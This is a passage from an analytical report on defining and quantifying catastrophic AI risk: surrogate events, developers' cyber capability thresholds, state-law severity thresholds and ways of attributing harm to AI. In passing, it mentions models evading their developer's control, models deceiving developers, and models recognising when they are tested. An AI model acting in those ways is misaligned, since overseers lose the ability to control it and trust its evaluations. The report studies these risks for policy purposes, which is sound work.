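| Harm through the surrogate | 0.01 × 0.2 | 0.00200 |
| Harm without the surrogate | 0.99 × 0.003 | 0.00297 |
| *Total* | | *0.00497* |

The surrogate misses about 60% of the risk. The harm is almost seventy times as likely if S happens as if it doesn't, but S happens in only 1% of cases, and the small risk without it applies in the other 99%. For the surrogate to miss less than a tenth of the risk, P(H|not S) would have to be about 0.0002, roughly a fifteenth of the figure in the example.

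This affects how much a safeguard appears to achieve. If better security at AI companies halved P(S), the total risk would fall by about 20%, from 0.00497 to 0.00399, but an analyst who looked only at the surrogate would report that the risk had halved. If hospitals bought bigger water tanks, P(H|S) and P(H|not S) would both fall, but P(S) wouldn't change.

The formula can also convert a limit on harm into a limit on the surrogate. Suppose a regulator will accept a probability of at most 0.001 for H. If H could occur only when S did, P(S) could be at most 0.001 ÷ 0.2, or 0.005. With the figures in the table, however, no limit on S would be strict enough, because the probability of H would be 0.003, three times the regulator's limit, even if S never happened.

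Setting a limit on a surrogate event S instead of on the harm H doesn't remove the uncertainty about harm. If the limit on the probability of H is 0.001 and experts can say only that P(H|S) is between 0.02 and 0.5, the right limit on the probability of S could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.05, assuming that H can happen only through S. Koessler and colleagues likewise expect the probability of a potentially harmful event, such as a successful cyberattack, to be easier to estimate than the probability of the harm itself, but they think it is even harder to decide how much of that probability to accept.

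A surrogate closer to the harm would usually miss less of the risk. Nearly every death from an attack on the pumps happens after someone has gained control of them, so "an attacker controls the pumps" would cover almost all of the risk. Before releasing a model, though, a developer can test for the capability but not for that event, and the harm can occur in far more ways without the capability than without control of the pumps. To find out how many, the analyst has to draw at least a rough fault tree for the harm and look for branches that don't contain the surrogate.

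### Where developers draw their lines

Most frontier AI companies use capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which they say they will add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues contrast these with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. In one of their examples, an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

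The table below gives one cyber threshold from each of four developers. The first comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The other three come from a comparison in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy quoted there. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. "Uplift" is how much AI assistance increases the likelihood or size of a harm.

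| Developer | Threshold | Place on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | A model can, unaided, build "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Capability |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | "The ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Capability, described by its possible use |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Capability, measured by expected harm |
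| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, outcome "Cyber 3" | "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through large-scale scams | Harm |

OpenAI's threshold is the easiest of the four to test in a laboratory, although people could argue over how many systems count as "many". A developer can't tell from test scores alone whether its model has reached Google DeepMind's threshold. Although that threshold is worded like a capability threshold, applying it requires estimating how likely attackers are to succeed and how much damage they would do.

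Meta starts from outcomes, which are at different points on the chain. "Cyber 3" is a harm, while "Cyber 1", the automated takeover of a well-defended company network, is a critical state because the company could still recover before it lost much. For each outcome, Meta gives a scenario and the capabilities that would make it possible. For the network takeover, the capability is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Meta therefore ends up with a capability test too, but readers can see which harm the test is meant to represent and question the connection.

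OpenAI's framework also defines the severe harm the company wants to prevent, in deaths and dollars, but does so separately from its tiers, which describe what a model can do. OpenAI's tests measure "proxies" for whether a model has reached a new tier. The tests therefore stand in for capability, which in turn stands in for harm, and either substitution can miss something. The company accounts for part of this problem by treating a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

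Jackson, Raman and their co-authors criticise many company thresholds for not making clear whether they describe a model alone or a model used by someone. A model might be unable to help a novice break into a well-defended network but still be very useful to an expert. Some companies, such as the smaller developer Magic, do specify the user. A model meets Magic's threshold if an attacker using it, with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars' worth of computing, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This threshold is closer to the "use" stage of the chain, and testing it would require a study with people as well as a model.

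*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's internal safety policy, objects to the policy's lower cyber threshold, "High". That threshold requires a model to automate attacks or the discovery of flaws, but models could help human attackers enormously before they automate anything. The objection again concerns the second term of the surrogate formula. If skilled people with a strong assistant can cause most of the harm, a threshold for automation will miss most of it.

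### What happens when a model crosses the line

OpenAI's Tier 3 has the same wording as the "Critical" cyber level in the company's internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. By 18 August, it had paused some training for two weeks and had its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

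A capability threshold let OpenAI act on its own tests without waiting for an attack or estimating how many people one would kill. OpenAI only had to be unable to rule the capability out. But the breach at Hugging Face had happened weeks before that announcement. A threshold set at a critical state, such as "an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems", would have been crossed as soon as the breach occurred, but not before.

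Crossing the threshold also isn't an undesired outcome in itself. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla had begun to release fixes. If the top event in a fault tree were "a model reaches the Critical level", this release would count as the disaster.

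The threshold is better understood as a trigger for safeguards. A top event at this point on the chain has to combine the capability with something going wrong. An example is "Someone outside the vetted group gets access to a model at the Critical level." Its causes include stolen passwords, a dishonest customer and a leak of the model from the company, and OpenAI can do something about all of them.

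### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

Touzet and colleagues object that capability tests measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself, and the same objection applies to capability thresholds. Two models with the same hacking skill carry different risks if one is available to anybody and the other only to vetted security teams. Koessler and colleagues add that developers who ignore likelihood may set a threshold too strictly, because attackers might never get access to the model or society might improve its defences. They also expect thresholds in different fields to unintentionally permit different amounts of risk. Because the thresholds have no common unit, a company might not notice that it is spending heavily to prevent a small danger from cyberattacks while doing little about a larger one from biological weapons.

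Risk thresholds have a common unit, such as expected deaths. They also let a company choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk, and they make it harder for managers to see an estimate and then decide that this much risk is acceptable. Their main advantage, according to Koessler and colleagues, is that they concern what the public cares about.

A major weakness of risk thresholds is that someone has to estimate the risk from little data. If a company may release a model only when its own estimate is below a limit, it has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and with so much uncertainty it can probably find a plausible-looking argument for one. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require outside assessors, or have different assessors estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one might judge whether the attackers could acquire the material and another whether they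 could release it, so that nobody could easily adjust the final number.

Capabilities are easier to measure, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "measurable" among its five criteria for tracking a capability. But this advantage is limited. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that models can recognise when someone is testing them and that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests. Many tests have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish one strong model from another. Jackson and colleagues conclude that test results are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or how damaging its use would be.

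Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. Companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model the routes to harm to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. This resembles the division of labour in US nuclear regulation. Touzet and colleagues describe a more direct role for risk estimates, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand.

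The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust the estimates. Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not to settle them, and would give them more weight if the estimates improved. This seems right while experts' figures can differ by a factor of ten or more. This approach still requires a company to state which harm it means and estimate how its capability threshold relates to that harm, even if the estimate is a wide range. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of the risk the capability threshold misses.

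### A network whose output is a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes another kind of final event. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable has a set of possible states with a probability for each. Arrows run from each variable to those it influences. For example, a model's autonomy might influence how many attacks a criminal can run at once. For each variable that others influence, the analyst fills in a table giving the probability of each state for every combination of those other variables' states.

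When new evidence arrives, such as a test result, an algorithm updates the probabilities throughout the network. It can also infer causes from outcomes. In the water company example, the probability that criminals had obtained the fully capable model was 0.01. If an analyst learned only that an AI-assisted attack had killed ten people, that probability would rise to 0.002 ÷ 0.00497, or about 0.40, so weaker models would still be the more likely explanation.

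The network's main output is a probability for each state of one or more "risk threshold nodes". A node's states might be "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". The network can combine evidence from every point on the chain, including capabilities, attackers' behaviour, defences and the way a company releases its model. An analyst can vary one input at a time to find out which advance in capability would do most to push the risk above the threshold, or which defence would do most to keep it below.

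The final event is thus a judgement about the world rather than an occurrence in it. The all-knowing judge in the clarity test could say whether an attacker had taken over the pumps, but not whether the risk was "intolerable" until someone stated a limit. Jackson and colleagues accept that society has to set this limit and that no statistical method can do so. Until it does, a 30% probability of "Intolerable" could mean quite different things in two companies' networks. If the limit is a number of expected deaths, the analyst has to estimate the harm after all.

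A network also can't be validated against data on intolerable AI risks, because there are none, and someone has to keep revising both its structure and its numbers. Its probability tables grow quickly. A variable that depends on ten others, each with two states, needs a table with 1,024 rows, and experts would have to supply many of the figures. A standard network has no loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

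In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare the network with a method by Murray and colleagues that ends at harm. Murray's team chooses representative scenarios and estimates how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. From these, the team calculates a range for expected annual damage, both without and with AI assistance. A regulator could use these estimates to compare AI with other dangers. The network is better suited to a company that must decide this month whether its latest test results should delay a release, provided the company has already defined "intolerable" in terms of some harm.

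## How much harm makes an outcome catastrophic

A top event that refers to harm needs a severity threshold, the amount of harm above which the outcome counts as catastrophic. Published thresholds range from serious injury to 51 people to the death of everyone on Earth. Two analysts estimating "the probability of an AI catastrophe" could therefore be studying events that differ by a factor of more than a hundred million in the number of people harmed.

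### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws with the same harm threshold. California's SB 53 came first and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

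Shortening this threshold to "50 deaths" changes which incidents count. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets the threshold, while one that kills exactly 50 and injures nobody else does not, unless it causes enough property damage.

New York's original bill had a higher casualty threshold. It covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has California's threshold and its single-incident clause. So does Illinois' SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety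 Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set the threshold at "mass casualties", without a number, or $500 million in damage.

The billion-dollar threshold applies to property, which all three laws define as "tangible or intangible". New York's law adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. Without that rule, a lawyer could argue that an attack on a large listed company had crossed the threshold simply because its share price fell. Much of the cost of a long blackout comes from lost work and sales, which the threshold would leave out if a court didn't treat lost output as lost property.

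The single-incident clause also affects the count. If an AI agent attacks thirty hospitals over six months and three patients die at each, whether the ninety deaths cross the law's threshold depends on whether the attacks count as one incident or thirty. None of the three laws defines "incident". The clause more clearly excludes harm that builds up over years.

All three laws set a much lower threshold for reporting incidents than the threshold of 50 people that governs what developers must plan for. A "critical safety incident" includes the loss of control or theft of a frontier model that results in death or bodily injury to even one person. It also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer and hurts nobody. California gives developers 15 days to report such an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

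California's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year and recommend updates, but the definition of catastrophic risk is not one of those it must review. New York and Illinois require annual reports, which can include recommended changes to any part of their laws.

### From thousands of deaths to extinction

Companies have used higher numbers. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) quotes a similar definition from the first version of Anthropic's safety policy (2023). That definition refers to "large-scale devastation" and gives thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, without making those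 numbers the threshold.

The EU's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for harm. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale. This definition covers kinds of harm that the American laws leave out, but it fails the clarity test, because the all-knowing judge would have to ask what "significant" meant.

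Scholars who study global catastrophes use much higher thresholds. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković declined to draw a sharp line, but wrote that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would be too little for a global catastrophe and that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion would be enough. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, set the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or a comparable impact.

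Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also includes permanent tyranny and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so large numbers of people could survive an existential catastrophe.

| Definition | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage | A single incident |
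| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None on size |
| EU, systemic risk | No number | No number | A significant impact that can spread at scale |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths are enough | $10 trillion is enough | Global scale |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | About a tenth of humanity killed | No number | Or a comparable impact |
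| Ord, existential catastrophe | No number | No number | Permanent loss of humanity's potential |

Some past events give a sense of these sizes, if we imagine AI had caused them. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Nobody was hurt, but the loss would exceed the American states' threshold. The Texas blackouts of February 2021 came with a winter storm that killed 246 people by the state's count, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. The disaster would far exceed the states' threshold but fall below OpenAI's on deaths, and probably on money too.

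Covid-19 would easily pass OpenAI's threshold, but it killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Whether it killed ten million people depends on how one counts. By the end of 2021, governments had reported about 5.4 million deaths, while the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million more deaths than usual in 2020 and 2021. A threshold in deaths therefore needs a rule for counting them, especially indirect ones, such as those of patients who die because a hospital has no water.

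### What the number does to the analysis

In many kinds of disaster, large events are rarer than small ones in a fairly regular way. The frequency F of events that kill more than x people falls roughly as a power of x:

F(x) = C × x^(−a)

C is a constant, and a measures how quickly large events become rare. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 1,000 multiplies x by 20, so it divides the frequency by 20^a. Events above the new threshold are 20 times rarer if a is 1, but only about 4.5 times rarer if a is 0.5. The difference between these two cases grows as the threshold rises.

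| Threshold raised from 50 deaths to | Frequency falls by a factor of, if a = 1 | If a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 450 |
| 800 million (about a tenth of humanity) | 16 million | 4,000 |

Both values are realistic for some kinds of event. Aaron Clauset and colleagues found in 2007 that a is roughly 1.4 for deaths in large terrorist attacks, and Clauset found in 2018 that it is about 0.5 for battle deaths in wars between states. Nobody knows the value for harm from AI. Such harm may not follow this kind of law, and the value probably differs between kinds of attack.

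The value of a also determines how much of the harm comes from the largest events. Suppose no event can kill more than ten million people. If a is 1, only about 5% of the events that kill over 50 people also kill over 1,000, but those events account for about 75% of the expected deaths. If a is 0.5, they are about 22% of the events and account for 99% of the expected deaths. A count of events above 50 deaths therefore consists mostly of smaller disasters, even though the larger ones cause most of the expected deaths.

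Changing the threshold can also change which cause matters most. Suppose AI-assisted cyberattacks that kill over 50 people happen at a rate of 0.02 a year, and biological attacks of that size at 0.002 a year. Suppose also that deaths from cyberattacks follow the pattern for terrorism (a = 1.4) and deaths from biological attacks follow the pattern for wars (a = 0.5). Both the rates and the assumption that these patterns carry over are invented.

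| Deaths above | Cyberattacks per year | Biological attacks per year | Biological share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00045 | 60% |
| 1 million | 0.00000002 | 0.000014 | Over 99% |

A government using the states' threshold would spend most of its money on protecting hospital and power company computers, while one using a threshold of a million deaths would spend nearly all of its money on preventing pandemics. Both could be using the same estimates and describe their spending as a response to catastrophic AI risk.

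### Deaths or dollars

The American laws and OpenAI's framework both set one threshold for the number of people harmed and another for monetary damage, and meeting either is enough. In a fault tree, this is an OR gate at the top, above two events that may have little in common. The Bybit theft cost over a billion dollars without injuring anyone, whereas an attack on a hospital could kill 60 patients and do hardly any damage to property.

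If an outcome is defined as either of two events, the more frequent event will dominate its probability. Suppose the annual probability is 0.001 for a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, 0.02 for one that destroys or steals over $1 billion in property, and 0.0005 for one that does both. The probability of an attack that does either is then 0.001 + 0.02 − 0.0005, or 0.0205. A safeguard that halved the probability of a deadly attack, without reducing that of a costly one, would lower this total only to 0.02025, or by about 1%.

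Combining a casualty threshold and a financial threshold in one definition also implies an exchange rate between them. If 50 casualties and $1 billion are equally catastrophic, each casualty is equivalent to $20 million. OpenAI's figures are too loose for an exact calculation, but 2,000 casualties and $200 billion would imply $100 million per casualty. Bostrom and Ćirković's figures of 10 million deaths and $10 trillion imply $1 million per death. Probably no one chose these rates deliberately, and the two thresholds in a definition may not have been meant to be equally bad, only for each to be bad enough to count as catastrophic.

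Keeping the "or" makes sense in law, since a developer should probably have to plan for both kinds of disaster. An analyst can still treat them as two top events, each with its own fault tree, and report a number for each. A monetary threshold also needs a base year. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys now, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller losses in real terms.

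### How forecasts move with the threshold

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record, estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as an event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median estimates for AI were as follows.

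| | AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

Killing nearly all of humanity rather than a tenth raises the number of deaths about tenfold, while the experts' median probability falls by a factor of 4 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 5.6. If we treat these as points on the curve above, a is about 0.6 for the experts and 0.75 for the superforecasters, which means both groups thought a very large AI disaster had a substantial chance of killing almost everyone. The calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people. The two groups also disagreed more about extinction, where their medians differ by a factor of about 8, than about catastrophe, where they differ by a factor of under 6.

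These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI has since advanced very quickly. But the comparison between the columns is still useful, because the same people answered both questions at the same time.

Two surveys that use the same severity threshold may still produce estimates that differ by a factor of two because of their wording. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. A separate group answered a question about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen,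 so it can't be more likely. The most natural explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

The survey question also combines extinction with disempowerment, which might kill nobody. Its 5% is therefore not directly comparable with the tournament's 3%, though journalists could describe both in headlines as the chance that AI "destroys humanity".

### Scales and curves

An analyst can use a severity scale instead of a single cut-off. Koessler and colleagues note that these scales can measure deaths, injuries or economic damage, either as exact numbers or in bands. Nuclear regulators use a scale with seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was a level 5 accident, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were level 7.

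Anna Katariina Wisakanto and her co-authors proposed a graded method for AI, adapted from the probabilistic risk assessment used for nuclear reactors. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors trace paths from a system's characteristics to harms in society, then place the risk in a band instead of calculating one probability. They use standard rubrics to judge intensity, so that two assessors who use the same word should mean roughly the same thing. They also record their assumptions and uncertainty, and combine the results in a "risk report card".

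Severity bands are useful because experts can estimate whether an outcome would kill hundreds of people or millions, but not whether it would kill 400 or 600. Bands also keep moderately bad outcomes in the analysis, whereas a cut-off at 1,000 deaths would exclude an outcome with 999. But bands hide differences within them. If one band runs from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, an assessor could record no change when a risk grew from 1,500 expected deaths to 9,000. A likely small harm and an unlikely huge one can also get the same overall risk label.

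Kaplan and Garrick's curve, which gives the probability of at least each level of damage, avoids both problems. Safety regulators already set limits in this form. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people in a single event should be intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants use a sloping line instead of a single point, and the maximum frequency falls a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths.

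The slope matters because a system can meet the limit at one point on the curve and exceed it at another. The British limit for 50 deaths is 0.0002 a year. Suppose the limit for 1,000 deaths is 20 times lower, at 0.00001. If a is 0.5, a system exactly at the first limit will kill more than 1,000 people with a frequency of about 0.000045 a year. That is 4.5 times the second limit, but an analyst who checked only the 50-death limit would miss the violation.

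The far end of the curve is difficult to estimate because there are no data there, and for AI there are few data even at the near end. A realistic compromise is to ask experts for three or four points, perhaps at 50 deaths, 1,000, a million and a tenth of humanity, and give a range for each. Readers who prefer a particular definition of catastrophe can then find the figure that matches it. A law still needs a cut-off, because a developer must know whether a duty applies.

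### Where the numbers come from

Kasirzadeh objects that developers have given no clear and rigorous justification for their thresholds. It isn't obvious whether the threshold should be 10,000 deaths, 100,000 or more, or whether financial damage becomes catastrophic at hundreds of millions of dollars or hundreds of billions. She adds that choosing a threshold raises the question of who has the authority to put a value on human life, and that countries with different thresholds could come into conflict.

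California's SB 53 opens with a long list of legislative findings, but none of them gives a reason for choosing 50 people. The British limit also starts at 50, but it sets a maximum frequency, so people can compare it with the record of other industries and argue that it is too strict or too lax. The American laws refer only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. A developer can't tell from that phrase whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths is a catastrophic risk or too remote to count.

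Kasirzadeh also warns that a developer could argue for a high threshold to avoid strict rules. This would be easy with the made-up biological attacks above. If the highest acceptable rate were 0.001 a year, the risk would be twice the limit with a threshold of 50 deaths, but less than half the limit with a threshold of 1,000.

As a remedy, she proposes international working groups of economists, ethicists and AI researchers to justify each threshold and decide how often to review it. That could take years. A simpler protection is to fix the threshold before anyone has made an estimate. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria while planning, before it identifies or analyses any risks. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits on risk. Giving regulators that role would also take the choice away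 from the companies with most to gain from it.

No argument will show that a threshold of 50 is right and 60 is wrong, but thresholds can still work, as speed limits do. As with the length of a blackout, the exact number matters only if it changes the decision. It does in the example of cyber and biological attacks, so the people who commissioned the analysis would have to say which size of disaster they most want to prevent.

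### What deaths and dollars leave out

Suppose a group of officers uses AI to take over a country without killing anyone or damaging property, then rules it for a century. This would fall below every numerical threshold in the table, but most people would consider it worse than the theft of $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, which exceeds the American states' threshold.

Part of the problem is ethical. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that limits on risk tend to favour general welfare over individual liberties, and outcomes over the way people reach them, but they reply that regulators can build other principles into the limits. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. Regulators can also consult the public or add a rule, such as requiring the consent of those affected. These measures help to distribute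 a risk of death more fairly, but they don't provide a way to express the loss of a right to vote as a number of deaths.

A count also leaves out whether the harm can be repaired. A city can rebuild after $100 billion of damage, but no amount of money restores an extinct species. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. The third outcome involves only about 1% more deaths than the second, but Parfit thought the difference between them was much greater than the difference between the first two, because only the third prevents all future generations.

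One response is to widen the definition, as the EU does by including "fundamental rights" and "society as a whole", and as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do by including "a comparable impact". A wider definition covers the bloodless coup but leaves the analyst to decide, case by case, which impacts are comparable. It seems better to give such outcomes their own top events. American legislators have in effect done this on a small scale, by requiring reports of certain kinds of deception by a model even if nobody is hurt.

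The analyst might define the coup as "a group uses AI to seize control of a national government and prevents the next constitutionally required election." For irreversible damage, the analyst can add a recovery time, such as "electricity supply in the affected region is still below half its previous level five years later." The judge in the clarity test could assess both, except that the coup definition doesn't specify how much use of AI is enough. But neither definition establishes permanence, because the electricity supply may recover after five years and the regime may fall before the following election.

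## When an outcome counts as caused by AI

Attackers who black out a city might use an AI model to write their attack code, or only to correct the spelling in their emails. Either attack could count as "AI-assisted", so a top event that mentions AI needs a rule for when AI counts as a cause. The choice of rule can change a risk estimate ninefold, even if everyone agrees about the facts.

### Four readings of "AI-caused"

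People who say that AI caused an attack could mean any of the following:

1. **Use:** the attackers used AI.
2. **Necessity:** the attack would not have succeeded without AI.
3. **Added likelihood:** AI made a successful attack more likely.
4. **Added likelihood over existing models:** one developer's model made a successful attack more likely than it already was with the models available.

Use is the easiest criterion to establish, because investigators may find the attackers' conversations with a model. But it also counts attacks in which AI only spell-checked emails, so as criminals adopt AI for ordinary office work, the number of "AI-caused" attacks would rise even if AI didn't help any of them succeed. Necessity excludes those cases, but it depends on what would have happened without AI. Investigators usually don't know that, unlike the all-knowing judge in the clarity test.

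Suppose a skilled group has a 90% chance of shutting down the town's water pumps unaided and a 95% chance with the newest AI model. The group uses the model and succeeds. Under the use reading, the attack counts as caused by AI because the group used the model. The attack probably fails the necessity test, since the group would very likely have succeeded anyway. AI as a whole raised the chance of success by five percentage points. If an older model had already raised it to 94%, the newest model added only one point.

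The readings also lead to different conclusions when several models are involved. If attackers need one model to find a flaw in the pump software and another to write convincing messages to the staff, each model is necessary. If two rival models could each do the whole job, neither is necessary, although AI as a whole is. Under the fourth reading, the order of release matters. If the two models are interchangeable, the first one released adds all the risk and the second adds none. If attackers need both models, the second adds all the risk.

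Anthropic's first safety policy defined a catastrophe as devastation that was "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it", so the model had to be both a direct and a necessary cause. Kasirzadeh objects that "directly" leaves out cases where AI acts through other causes, such as an AI arms race that makes a war more likely. She adds that a definition written around a single model can miss a group of models that are each below the danger threshold but exceed it together.

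Meta's 2025 framework is narrower still. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) quotes its rule that a model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two developers released equally dangerous models, neither model would meet that condition. The paper compares this kind of reasoning to an asbestos case in which a worker spends a career at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because a strict necessity test would excuse them all.

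### The same losses under each reading

Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt one kind of cyberattack 100 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. With the newest model, they make 150 attempts a year and 3% succeed. With the previous model, annual losses are $20 million. All these figures are invented.

| Situation | Successful attacks per year | Annual loss |
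|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 × 2% = 2 | $10 million |
| Previous model | 4 | $20 million |
| Newest model | 150 × 3% = 4.5 | $22.5 million |

If every attacker uses AI, the whole $22.5 million counts as caused by AI under the use reading. Under added likelihood, only the $12.5 million increase over the situation without AI counts. The developer of the newest model would report $2.5 million, because it would compare that model with the previous one. A regulator that tolerated at most $10 million a year would find the risk unacceptable on the first two figures and acceptable on the third.

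The necessity test also gives $12.5 million, as long as AI never causes an attack to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. In that case, 2.5 of the 4.5 successful attacks, or 56%, needed AI. Nobody can tell which ones, but any given attack more likely than not needed it. American courts have sometimes used similar arithmetic in toxic chemical cases, asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. If the baseline is the previous model rather than no AI, only 0.5 of the 4.5 attacks, or 11%, needed the newest model, so its developer could argue that any given attack would probably have succeeded without it.

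An analyst can put an event defined by use or necessity directly into a fault tree, because each attack either fits the definition or doesn't. Added likelihood is the difference between two probabilities, so the analyst has to calculate the tree once with AI and once without it, then subtract.

### How Murray and colleagues estimate uplift

In practice, nobody can observe the same year with and without AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to estimate both. They take one scenario at a time, which they define by the attacker, the target and the type of attack, and split its risk into four factors:

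- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each makes in a year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

Multiplied together, these give an expected annual loss.

The baseline is an estimate of each factor for attackers who have no AI or get negligible benefit from it. The researchers base it on historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and an expert on the relevant danger reviews the result. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it out. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one person.

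To estimate uplift, the analysts link each factor to a test of AI capability. They ask experts to imagine that a certain task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve and that the attackers have full access to the model. The experts then give a best guess for the factor, its lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They discuss their answers as a group and revise them separately. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a range for the annual loss. With this link, the analysts can estimate a new model's risk from its test score without assembling the experts again.

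### Nine cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs, through ransomware and infrastructure sabotage, to espionage by the most capable states. In these models, an attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. The capability tests are Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

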